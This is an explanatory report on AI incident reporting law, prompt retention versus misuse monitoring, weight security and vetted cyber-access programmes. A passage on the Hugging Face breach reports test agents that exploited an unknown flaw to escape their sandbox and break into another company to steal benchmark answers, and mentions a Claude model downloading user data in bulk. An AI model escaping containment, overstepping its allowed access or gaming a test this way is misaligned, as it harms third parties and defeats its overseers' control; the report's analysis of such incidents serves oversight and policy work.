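A company keeps its logs internal unless a law requires it to disclose what they show or it decides to do so itself. Three sets of reporting rules matter most for the two kinds of harm. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gives the European definition of a serious incident, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* sets out the deadlines for high-risk systems. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* shows that the Act specifies no number of days for models with systemic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains that state's rules.

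| | High-risk system (EU) | Model with systemic risk (EU) | Frontier model (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious harm to property or the environment; a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | A serious incident involving the model | Death or injury after theft of, or tampering with, model weights; death or injury from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
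| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives it | National market surveillance authority | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority |

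Suppose that in 2028, with the high-risk rules in force, an update to a CV-sorting tool cuts the share of women who reach an interview from 20 per cent to 12 per cent, while the share for men stays at 20 per cent. Employers in five EU countries use the tool. One employer notices the drop after a month, and must tell the vendor and then the national authority. The vendor checks its logs and finds that the drop began on the day of the update.

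Unlawful discrimination breaches EU law that protects a fundamental right, so the vendor must report this as a serious incident. It would normally have 15 days, but because there are victims in several countries, this may count as a widespread infringement, which would shorten the deadline to two days. Before notifying the authority, the vendor must not change the tool in a way that could obscure the cause. If the tool runs on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, that model's developer may also have to report, depending on whether the fault lies in the model or in the vendor's update. SB 53 does not require anyone to report the incident.

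The Hugging Face breach is a real incident at the other extreme. OpenAI was using hacking exercises in a sandbox to test agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. According to KQED, a Californian broadcaster, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the tests.

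The EU's high-risk rules do not cover a hacking exercise. SB 53 looks like a much better fit, but only its clause on deception could apply, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. In July, Arnold and Llerena found it uncertain whether the incident met each of the clause's three conditions. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every means available. The test was arguably not designed to provoke deception, so the clause's exception for such tests might not apply. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. New York and Illinois have copied SB 53's definition.

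The European rule for models with systemic risk might cover a similar case through its clause on fundamental rights. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from its victim. If an agent took Europeans' personal data in this way, the break-in could breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. A developer could respond that the Act excludes testing of models before they reach the market, and it is uncertain whether that argument would succeed. Still, a rule meant to protect individuals could lead to a report on loss of control that California's catastrophe law does not require.

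### Near misses and missing records

All three regimes mostly cover incidents that have already caused harm. They usually exclude an agent's failed attempt to escape its sandbox, or a would-be attacker's request that a safety classifier blocks. Arnold and Llerena object that a law triggered only by mass casualties gives officials little information they would not get anyway. They would have companies report whatever is most likely to change the public's understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or the failure of a safeguard. To limit the burden, a company could send a short notice first and the details once it had dealt with the problem. Even OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

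Public incident databases do not fill this gap. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative collects media reports of AI incidents, and the OECD runs a similar monitor, with which the EU wants its own reporting to align (Taylor Wessing, 2025). These databases suit discrimination cases fairly well, because someone wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm can talk to a journalist. They are less likely to record a failed sandbox escape, which has no victim and may be known only to the developer's staff.

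The developer of an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, receives no logs from copies on other people's computers. Companies could also choose to monitor less. De Mello Barreto (2025) warns in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that a duty to report only the problems a company discovers may encourage it to stop looking for them, or to move to encrypted systems that it cannot monitor.

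Companies that find an incident have legal reasons to hesitate before reporting it. Under the EU's high-risk rules, a report can lead to enforcement measures within seven days, according to Latham & Watkins. The European Commission says that reporting an incident with a systemic-risk model is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the facts in the report may still be damaging. California's attorney general announced an investigation of the OpenAI breach after the company voluntarily disclosed it. Outside evaluators may be the first to see an incident, but SB 53 does not protect them from retaliation if they report it, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. Letting companies submit anonymised reports, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, would reduce companies' fear of reporting but make it harder for officials to ask follow-up questions.

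### Getting reports to other developers

A developer could use a competitor's incident report to check its own systems for the same weakness, but SB 53 does little to make this possible. A report need only give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Officials may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal website. Other developers are not on the list, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state will publish its first yearly summary in January 2027, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated. A developer might learn from such a summary that two sandboxes had failed, but not how. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, concludes that California still has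 to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

OpenAI's public account prompted Anthropic's review, and staff found the first three break-ins within three days, although the earliest dated from April. A confidential report to a state office would have prompted that search only if the office had passed on a warning. SB 53's confidentiality protects trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, but a state office could warn other developers to check their test environments for internet access without revealing either.

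A dangerous user whom one developer bans can open an account with another, so de Mello Barreto argues for a central body that would alert developers to such risks. American law offers two precedents for such reporting. Online services must report any child sexual abuse material they detect to a national centre, but they have no duty to search for it. Courts have upheld this arrangement partly because the government does not order the searches. Banks have a heavier duty, because they must keep records of customers' identities and transactions and report transactions above certain thresholds. The Supreme Court upheld those rules in 1974.

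The bank model would make it harder for companies to avoid learning about misuse, but chatbot conversations can reveal far more about a person than a list of payments. De Mello Barreto therefore suggests that automated systems look only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon. The law could forbid companies to hand over unflagged conversations in bulk, require deletion after a set period, and bar the police from using the data to pursue other crimes.

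A central body would also need a way to correct its mistakes. If one classifier wrongly flagged a vaccine researcher as a suspected attacker and the body sent the name to every developer, the researcher could lose access to all the leading models at once. Fairness assessments look for this kind of correlated harm in hiring tools, and the remedy is similar. The developer should keep the evidence behind the flag, and the researcher should be able to challenge it.

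## Data minimisation and monitoring for misuse

Customers' prompts may include a patient's symptoms, a client's legal problem or a bank's source code. Responsible AI frameworks push companies to keep less of this material and delete it sooner, but developers want to keep it longer so they can detect attackers who work slowly. In 2026 this conflict led to a dispute between leading developers and some of their largest customers.

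### What data protection law requires

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets the basic rules for handling personal data. *Purpose limitation* requires a company to collect data for specified, legitimate purposes and bars it from using the data in ways incompatible with them. *Data minimisation* limits the data to what is necessary for those purposes. *Storage limitation* restricts how long the company may keep the data in a form that identifies people.

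An employer that collects CVs to fill a warehouse job, for example, doesn't need to ask about applicants' religion. It can't sell the CVs to an advertiser, and once it has filled the job and the time for complaints has passed, it should delete them or make them anonymous.

The GDPR lets a company choose how long to keep personal data, but the company must be able to justify the period. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the GDPR's data protection principles up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company can specify catching misuse as a purpose for keeping data, and the GDPR's preamble accepts network security as a legitimate interest. The law therefore leaves room for a developer to keep prompts and search them for attackers, provided it can show that it needs them, restricts who reads them and deletes them on time.

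*Zero data retention* goes further, with the provider promising not to store a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms ask for it because of industry rules and their commitments to clients. The 2026 dispute was mostly about the provider's commercial promise and only indirectly about the GDPR.

### Sixty steps in ninety days

Some misuse is obvious from a single request. A safety classifier can block a request for a nerve agent recipe, and the developer can then discard the request. Other misuse, such as the attack on a water company split between three accounts, is visible only across many requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave a similar example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, of a question about a weakness in a company's software followed later by one about remote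 access or security tools.

Suppose an attacker needs a model's help with 60 such steps and spreads them evenly over 90 days. Software that checks each request without storing it can examine only one step at a time. A 30-day log never holds more than about 20 of the steps, and holding all 60 would take a log of about 90 days.

The missing 40 steps matter a great deal if each one is weak evidence. Say that one account in a million belongs to an attacker of this kind, and that each step is 1.3 times as common among attackers as among legitimate engineers. If the steps are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the odds by 1.3. (All these figures are invented.)

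| Steps in view | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the account belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | About 1 in 770,000 |
| 20 | 190 | About 1 in 5,300 |
| 60 | 6.9 million | About 87 per cent |

A developer that suspended every account this suspicious would suspend thousands of engineers for each attacker if it could see 20 steps, but if it could see 60, most of the accounts it suspended would belong to attackers.

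Real evidence would accumulate more slowly, because the steps of one project partly repeat the same information. Real attackers also make mistakes, and one careless request might be enough to expose them. A 30-day log is long enough to catch fast attacks, such as rewording a blocked request hundreds of times in an afternoon. But an attacker who knows the length of the log could spread the same work over 180 days, leaving only 10 steps in the log at any one time.

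Developers can store less than the full text of prompts. Software could update a single suspicion score for each account after every request and then discard the prompt, so that the score on day 90 reflected all 60 steps. This fits data minimisation much better, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. Nobody could check which requests had raised an innocent engineer's score, and investigators who learned of a new kind of attack could not search old prompts for it. Still, as Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told the Chinese trade site CBINEWS in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time.

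Another option is to study usage in bulk. Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries, and shows analysts descriptions of only those groups above a minimum size. It has helped Anthropic find networks of accounts producing spam. The minimum size protects individual users, but it would also hide a lone attacker whose conversations resemble nobody else's.

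### Anthropic's 30-day rule and what replaced it

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day storage of all prompts and responses for its most capable models, on every platform that offers them. The rule, set out in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, covered Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same model with more safeguards. Individual subscribers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations for safety purposes. Organisations with zero data retention had to turn storage on or stay with older models.

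Anthropic assured customers that its staff could read a conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. It said that a small group of approved reviewers would read these conversations using tools that prevented copying, and that a log they could not alter would record each access. It also said it would delete the data after 30 days unless the data was part of a safety investigation or the law required otherwise. Anthropic's general policy allowed it to keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

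Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, refused to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have stored its secret questions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later listed more practical objections from companies in regulated industries. A business that gives its data to a new vendor may have to notify all its customers and amend their contracts. Many firms also have rules about who may read privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, and those rules would not allow an Anthropic reviewer to read them.

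In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would threaten its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, did not follow. On 19 August it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero retention, and it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the 30 days of data but lets customers store it themselves. More than 100 customers had helped with the design. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they included security chiefs from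 large American banks, who wanted to settle who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what automated review could access, and when a human could look.

The new system was not ready, so in the meantime Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention. Within three months of introducing a safeguard that it considered essential, the company had waived it for some customers. It may have judged those customers to be low-risk, but the episode still suggests that a developer will find it hard to keep logs that its rivals do not require.

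OpenAI began a phased release of Private Safety Processing on 22 September, and its documentation now refers to the technical white paper it had promised for that month. Anthropic was still phasing in its replacement in November. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule remains the default and has applied to Fable 5.2 since 9 November. Eligible organisations can still get temporary zero retention for internal business applications, but Anthropic can withdraw it. Anthropic's real-time safety classifiers check all traffic, with or without zero retention.

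Neither system is for individual subscribers. OpenAI's zero-retention controls exclude people on its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, so someone who asks ChatGPT about an illness gets less privacy than a bank that uses OpenAI's models to write marketing copy.

### How the designs differ

OpenAI's announcement gave few technical details. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an account of OpenAI's implementation guide by the consultancy Convective, provides more. The table compares OpenAI's version for zero-retention customers with Anthropic's two arrangements.

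| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Zero retention with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where prompts and responses stay | With Anthropic, or in the customer's cloud environment if it uses Claude through Amazon or Google | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer, if it chooses | The customer can hold one, and OpenAI's key alone then cannot open the records |
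| What software reads | Traffic across the 30-day period | A rolling window of traffic | Each exchange as it happens, then patterns across related exchanges |
| What signal leaves | Flagged conversations, to approved Anthropic reviewers | Flags, to the customer | The alert's category and severity, to OpenAI; the full alert, to the customer |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, while OpenAI decides whether to restrict the account |

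Private Safety Processing appears to store less than the phrase "patterns across related interactions" might suggest. According to Convective, the system saves an exchange when a classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it. It encrypts the exchange and keeps it in the customer's storage for 30 days, and the customer must not set that storage to delete the record sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is.

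This matters for the 60-step attack, in which every step looks innocent. If the classifier referred none of the steps and the sampling rule took one exchange in ten (a rate invented for illustration), the store would hold about two steps at a time instead of 20. It would hold more if the classifier referred exchanges on fairly weak grounds, as it may well do. Anthropic describes a review of a whole window of traffic, which should catch more slow attacks but would also mean storing far more innocent conversations.

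In both new designs, the provider's software reads text that the provider's staff cannot. The software has to decrypt a record before searching it, wherever the record is stored. A customer therefore has to trust that the software sends out only a flag, and that nobody at the provider can change the software to send more.

*Confidential computing* could reduce the need for trust. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read. Before sending any data, the customer gets a signed fingerprint of the program from the chip and checks that it matches the program they agreed to, a process called *remote attestation*. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that does this for language models on commercially available Intel and NVIDIA processors, and keeps a tamper-proof log of the software it runs. A provider could put its misuse detector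 in the same sealed area and allow it to output only a category and a severity.

Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy infrastructure, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such guarantees are stronger than a written policy. Tetali also lists open problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. A provider must update its detector often because attackers adapt, and every update produces a new fingerprint that somebody has to approve. If customers inspect the detector's code to make sure it leaks nothing, a malicious customer learns how to evade the detector. An independent inspector could check the code for everyone, but then customers would have to trust the inspector.

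### When nobody at the provider can read a flagged prompt

Human reviewers catch some of the software's mistakes, and Anthropic accepts that they still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under the new designs, these reviewers work for the customer. According to Gogia in CBINEWS, Anthropic, under its original rule, wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert.

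Customers can investigate some attacks better than Anthropic can. If a thief steals a bank employee's password and uses the bank's account to write malware, the bank can find out within minutes that the employee was on holiday, while Anthropic's reviewers would see only some suspicious code. Anthropic says that stolen credentials have been used in some of the misuse it has seen, and that they are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour. In these cases, sending the flag to the customer both protects privacy and improves the response.

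Sending alerts to the customer and storing the records in the customer's own cloud account works badly when the customer is the attacker. A front company that had passed the provider's identity checks could use the alerts to learn which requests set off the detector. It could also delete the stored records. OpenAI can still suspend the account, because it sees the category and severity of each alert. But a hospital testing its own defences could produce the same alert as a criminal preparing to attack one, and only the customer has the text that would distinguish them. OpenAI lets customers share that text when they appeal, but an attacker would submit an invented, innocent version unless the provider held a hash of the original to compare it with.

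To get around this problem, OpenAI can use Safety Retention, which withdraws zero retention from a particular customer when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent activity that poses a severe risk. Its staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag. OpenAI gives the customer written notice first, which is fair to an honest business but also alerts anyone misusing the service. Withdrawing zero retention at that point is also too late to recover the prompts that made OpenAI suspicious. Under another option, Private Retention, OpenAI stores the encrypted content but excludes human review unless the law requires it.

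Separate storage also makes it harder to link attacks on different customers. Suppose the 60-step attacker had stolen passwords from three companies and divided the work equally among their accounts. Each company's 30-day window would hold about seven steps. A provider that stored all the traffic together could connect these steps through shared features, such as a reused piece of code. With separate storage, that would be possible only if the monitoring software combined results across customers.

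The new design also makes retrospective searches harder. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic could search its old test transcripts for behaviour it had not known to look for. To do the same with customer traffic, it would need the detector to run again over data that customers control, before the 30 days ran out.

Because American law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps images flagged by its classifier for manual review, even under zero retention. A legislature could create a similar exception for strong evidence of work on a biological weapon. That exception would be harder to apply, because text about pathogens is much more ambiguous than an image of abuse, and a wrong flag could expose a vaccine laboratory's unpublished research.

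OpenAI and Anthropic have each given plausible examples of attacks that can only be detected by looking at stored requests together, but their announcements contain no figures on how many attacks can be detected with a 30-day log but not by checking requests one at a time. Without such figures, customers can't tell how much safety they gain in exchange for the privacy they lose, and regulators can't tell whether the gain makes the storage necessary.

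### Stolen prompts and a court order

Stored prompts can leak, and a promise not to store them can fail. In November 2026, HD Moore of Dragos, an industrial security company, reported evidence of both in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Since July, Dragos had sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web link and working login details, such as keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the links or login details. If a person or program did, the researchers could tell which prompt it had read and which service the prompt had gone through.

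*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three companies that host models, and that none of them knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 of the planted Amazon keys, and tested some of the keys within hours. The hosts were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly took those as well.

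In the other two breaches, some of the stolen prompts carried a zero-retention flag, which instructs the host not to store them (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). As Moore noted, the flag doesn't help when an attacker is already inside the system. The host still has to read each prompt, and the attacker can copy it then.

Zero retention still limits the damage from a breach. If a customer sends 1,000 prompts a day to a host that stores nothing, an intruder who copies traffic for two hours gets about 83 prompts. If the host also keeps a 30-day log and the intruder can open it, the intruder gets about 30,000. Some of those prompts could contain details of unrepaired security flaws or dangerous biological research, so minimisation also has some value against catastrophic misuse. Keeping the log with the customer, under the customer's keys, puts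 it out of reach of an intruder who has broken into the host, but the customer then has to protect it.

Dragos also found leaks that involved no break-in. In one online marketplace, requests go to whichever reseller offers the lowest price, and a reseller could turn on logging and read them. The resellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections, and they tried the stolen logins by hand. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the links in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to the laboratory's models, including about two thirds of those with instructions not to collect or retain data.

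OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different hosts, acted on the findings within days. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three hosts and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's connection to one model), some of them as a precaution. OpenRouter also notified customers and began adapting the researchers' method for regular use. By 1 December it had not named the three hosts. The findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself, but until an outsider tested the hosts' promises, the company had been passing them on to customers without knowing that some were false.

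The explanation from MiniMax, a Chinese developer, is the most relevant to misuse monitoring. In a notice on 24 November, the company said that its security monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, including zero-retention ones, stored them in security logs and opened some of them. MiniMax then switched the mechanism off for the affected routes and deleted the links. It reported no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties. If this account is right, the company unintentionally broke its privacy promise through a tool meant to detect threats. The same could happen at any developer where separate teams build the misuse detector and the zero-retention service.

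Courts can also extend a retention period. From May to September 2025, a court order in *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI required the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations users had erased themselves. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero-retention customers because it had never stored their data. People who had deleted a conversation about a divorce or an illness were not parties to the lawsuit and could not prevent the order. A developer that promises to delete data after 30 days may therefore be unable to keep that promise. Nobody has yet tested whether a court could reach logs in a customer's own storage through a lawsuit against the developer.

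Customers who stop believing such promises can leave and run an open-weight model on their own hardware. The cheapest ready-made machine that Dragos lists for this costs $6,950, although the company thinks that for most teams running models locally makes sense only for the most sensitive work. A retention rule that drives cautious businesses away does little harm to detection, because those businesses were unlikely to be attackers. But a thief who stole their accounts could then use them on a system that no outsider monitors.

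### Bias audits need sensitive data too

Fairness work faces the same obstacle. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 100 of them from an ethnic minority. A CV-sorting tool selects 20 per cent of each group for interview, which is 180 from the majority and 20 from the minority. After an update, it selects 190 from the majority and 10 from the minority. The minority's chance of an interview has halved, but an auditor without data on ethnicity would see no change because the total is still 200.

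Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, which makes it easier to test whether a tool disadvantages women or older workers than whether it disadvantages Muslims or disabled people. Guessing ethnicity from names or postcodes does not avoid the problem, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data from which someone can infer a protected trait may fall under the same rule.

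Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act creates a narrow way through. In its original form, it lets the vendor of a high-risk system use these sensitive categories when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The vendor must meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not do the job;
- the vendor limits reuse of the data and protects it with current security and privacy techniques, such as replacing names with codes;
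- only authorised people have access, and the vendor documents that access;
- no other party receives the data;
- the vendor deletes it after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first;
- the vendor's records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would have worked.

This permission did not cover an employer testing a tool it had bought, or the developer of a general-purpose model. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to organisations that use AI systems, and to systems and models outside the high-risk list. The July 2026 amendments extended the legal basis for some kinds of bias detection, as Orrick reported.

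Several of the conditions resemble the assurances that Anthropic gave its customers in June: a stated purpose, a few authorised readers, a record of access and a date for deletion. They also have similar drawbacks. A vendor that deletes its ethnicity data after fixing one bias has to collect it again to check next year's update, and a ban on sharing makes it hard for an outside auditor to repeat the test.

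A bias audit is much easier to reconcile with privacy than monitoring for misuse is. An auditor needs only the interview rate for each group, and can calculate it from a sample of a few thousand people, some of whom may volunteer their details. The auditor can then delete the names. Someone searching for the 60-step attacker has to cover every account, because a sample would probably miss the only one that matters, and has to be able to trace a suspicious pattern back to a particular customer.

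## Limits on who may use a model

Monitoring can catch attackers only after they have started using a model. Access controls work earlier, and a developer needs them for three different things. It has to limit which employees can read personal data, such as customers' prompts. It has to limit who can copy the model's weights, because a thief could run them without any of the developer's safeguards. And it has to limit which customers can use dangerous capabilities, such as writing working attack code, even though those customers never touch the weights or anyone else's data. (A developer that publishes its weights loses control of the capabilities as well.)

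Most companies have practice controlling access to personal data, because privacy law requires it. Much of that practice carries over to model weights. It helps less with deciding who may use a model's capabilities, because the developer has to judge people it doesn't know.

### Protecting weights like personnel files

*Least privilege* is the rule that each person or program gets only the access a task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. Under a sound privacy programme, a recruiter can open applications for the vacancies they are filling but not medical records. The recruiter's role determines their normal access, and a manager has to approve anything beyond it. A log records which files the recruiter opened, and the IT department closes the account on the day they leave.

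These four measures also protect weights. An engineer who designs the chat window has a role that doesn't give access to the weights. Someone who must move the weights to a new data centre gets approval for that one transfer, and the log shows if the same account copies them again. When employees leave, their passwords are disabled.

Least privilege also applies to AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum counts a model's permissions and its sandbox as access controls. If an agent that fixes bugs can open one code repository and nothing else, it can't copy its own weights to an outside server, whatever its aims. So this part of a privacy programme helps against misalignment as well as misuse, provided the agent can't break out of its sandbox.

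Model weights are easier to protect than personal data in one respect, because the files are so large. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte, and the developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold it to one megabit per second. Copying the weights would take about 93 days, so someone would have a good chance of noticing. At the same speed, a thief could copy a million short customer records (about one gigabyte) in a little over two hours. The limit leaves room for roughly 20,000 words of responses a second, but a busy service would need a higher limit.

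A state intelligence service can get around an ordinary privacy programme without setting off its controls. It can bribe or threaten an engineer who is authorised to use the weights, so that the log records only authorised access. It can also tamper with equipment before delivery or use software flaws that nobody else knows about. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

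| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading states' cyber units in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same units in their top-priority operations |

Roles, approvals, access records and prompt removal of access, on top of competent IT security, probably take a company to about SL2 and part of the way to SL3. The higher levels need measures that no privacy regulator would ask of an employer, such as isolated networks, hard limits on outgoing traffic, and hardware that runs a model without exposing its weights. The RAND team judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would require help from national security agencies.

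Defending against states can also harm the developer's own staff. A company worried that a state might coerce its employees has a reason to look more closely at those with relatives in certain countries, and that can easily become discrimination by national origin. Requiring two people to approve every transfer of the weights gives some of the same protection and treats all employees alike.

### Applying to Anthropic

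Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains why the company runs a trusted-access scheme for vetted defenders. The skills needed to find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it, so the company's generally available models block most cyber work, including much that defenders need to do.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. In October it merged Glasswing with a separate verification programme, as Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

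| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, including writing attack code | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
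| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Suppose a firm with three employees tests the defences of small hospitals and wants the Red Team tier. An administrator applies through an online portal and describes the firm's work. To verify the firm, Anthropic needs its legal name, address and registration number. The administrator also needs an original government photo ID, and a phone with a camera in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie.

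The firm must then show that it does this work. One strong proof is enough, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. Without one, the firm must have been registered for at least a year, advertise its testing services publicly, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a recent client reference, contract or test report. It must also attest to its own security, including background checks on staff and sign-in methods that resist phishing.

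A firm's approval covers only its own systems. Testing a hospital's systems requires separate approval, under which the firm's staff run the model and the hospital receives finished reports. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation for Specialized access.

Once the firm has access, Anthropic normally stores the firm's prompts and the responses, and people can review whatever the software flags. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected firm can apply again after seven days.

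An earlier application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded all organisations with zero data retention. The programme still generally requires retention, but an organisation that already has an exemption for Claude Fable or Claude Mythos can now use it with zero retention for internal work. A customer with zero retention on older models only remains ineligible unless it gets that exemption or accepts storage. Eligible organisations will have another option once customer-controlled storage is generally available.

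### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI's scheme is called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue covers everyday defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers advanced security tests and gives access to specialised models. OpenAI considers the risk and the applicant's identity, intended use, and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key (a small device that proves who is signing in). They then go through a government ID check and a "know your customer" check like a bank's, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Companies go through a separate review, and one of their administrators must submit the request.

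Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for security firms that serve clients. Reduced refusals are off by default. An administrator has to enable them for particular people or projects, and users of OpenAI's coding app then switch them on for a request. Because of this least-privilege approach, a thief who steals an ordinary employee's password at an approved bank gets only the standard model.

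Monitoring is stricter for the most powerful tool. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model trained to find flaws and confirm that they can be exploited. A Red customer needs further approval to use it and must connect from network addresses on an approved list. A customer with zero retention must also set up Private Safety Processing so that OpenAI can still look for patterns of misuse.

An individual who switches off the extra account security, or has no qualifying key left, can lose access and have to reapply. OpenAI warns that its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. It also removed some individuals' access after correcting an error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

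### How many get in, and who does not

Project Glasswing started with about 50 participants and added 150 more organisations in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces as of early September. These figures count those admitted but not those who applied, so outsiders can't work out an approval rate or tell which kinds of applicant are turned away.

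The published rules make access difficult for a skilled tester working alone, who can't use Anthropic's Red Team tier as an individual. If the tester forms a company, it will need an accreditation or a credited discovery, because a one-person firm can't meet the alternative of employing two certified testers. A large bank can satisfy much of the evidence requirement with documents it already has, such as the cybersecurity section of its annual report.

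Independent researchers also get weaker tools from OpenAI than from Anthropic. Daybreak Blue on its own does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model, and individuals can't apply for Red. Anthropic's Defense tier gives approved individuals the latest Mythos model, though with tighter limits on how they may use it.

Identity checks exclude people for reasons unrelated to risk. A refugee may have no accepted document. A researcher who has published for years under a pseudonym may be unable to link that work to a passport, and Anthropic wants the name on the evidence to match the person it is verifying. If software compares the selfie with the ID photo, it may fail more often for some ethnic groups, as NIST found in 2019 for many face-recognition programs.

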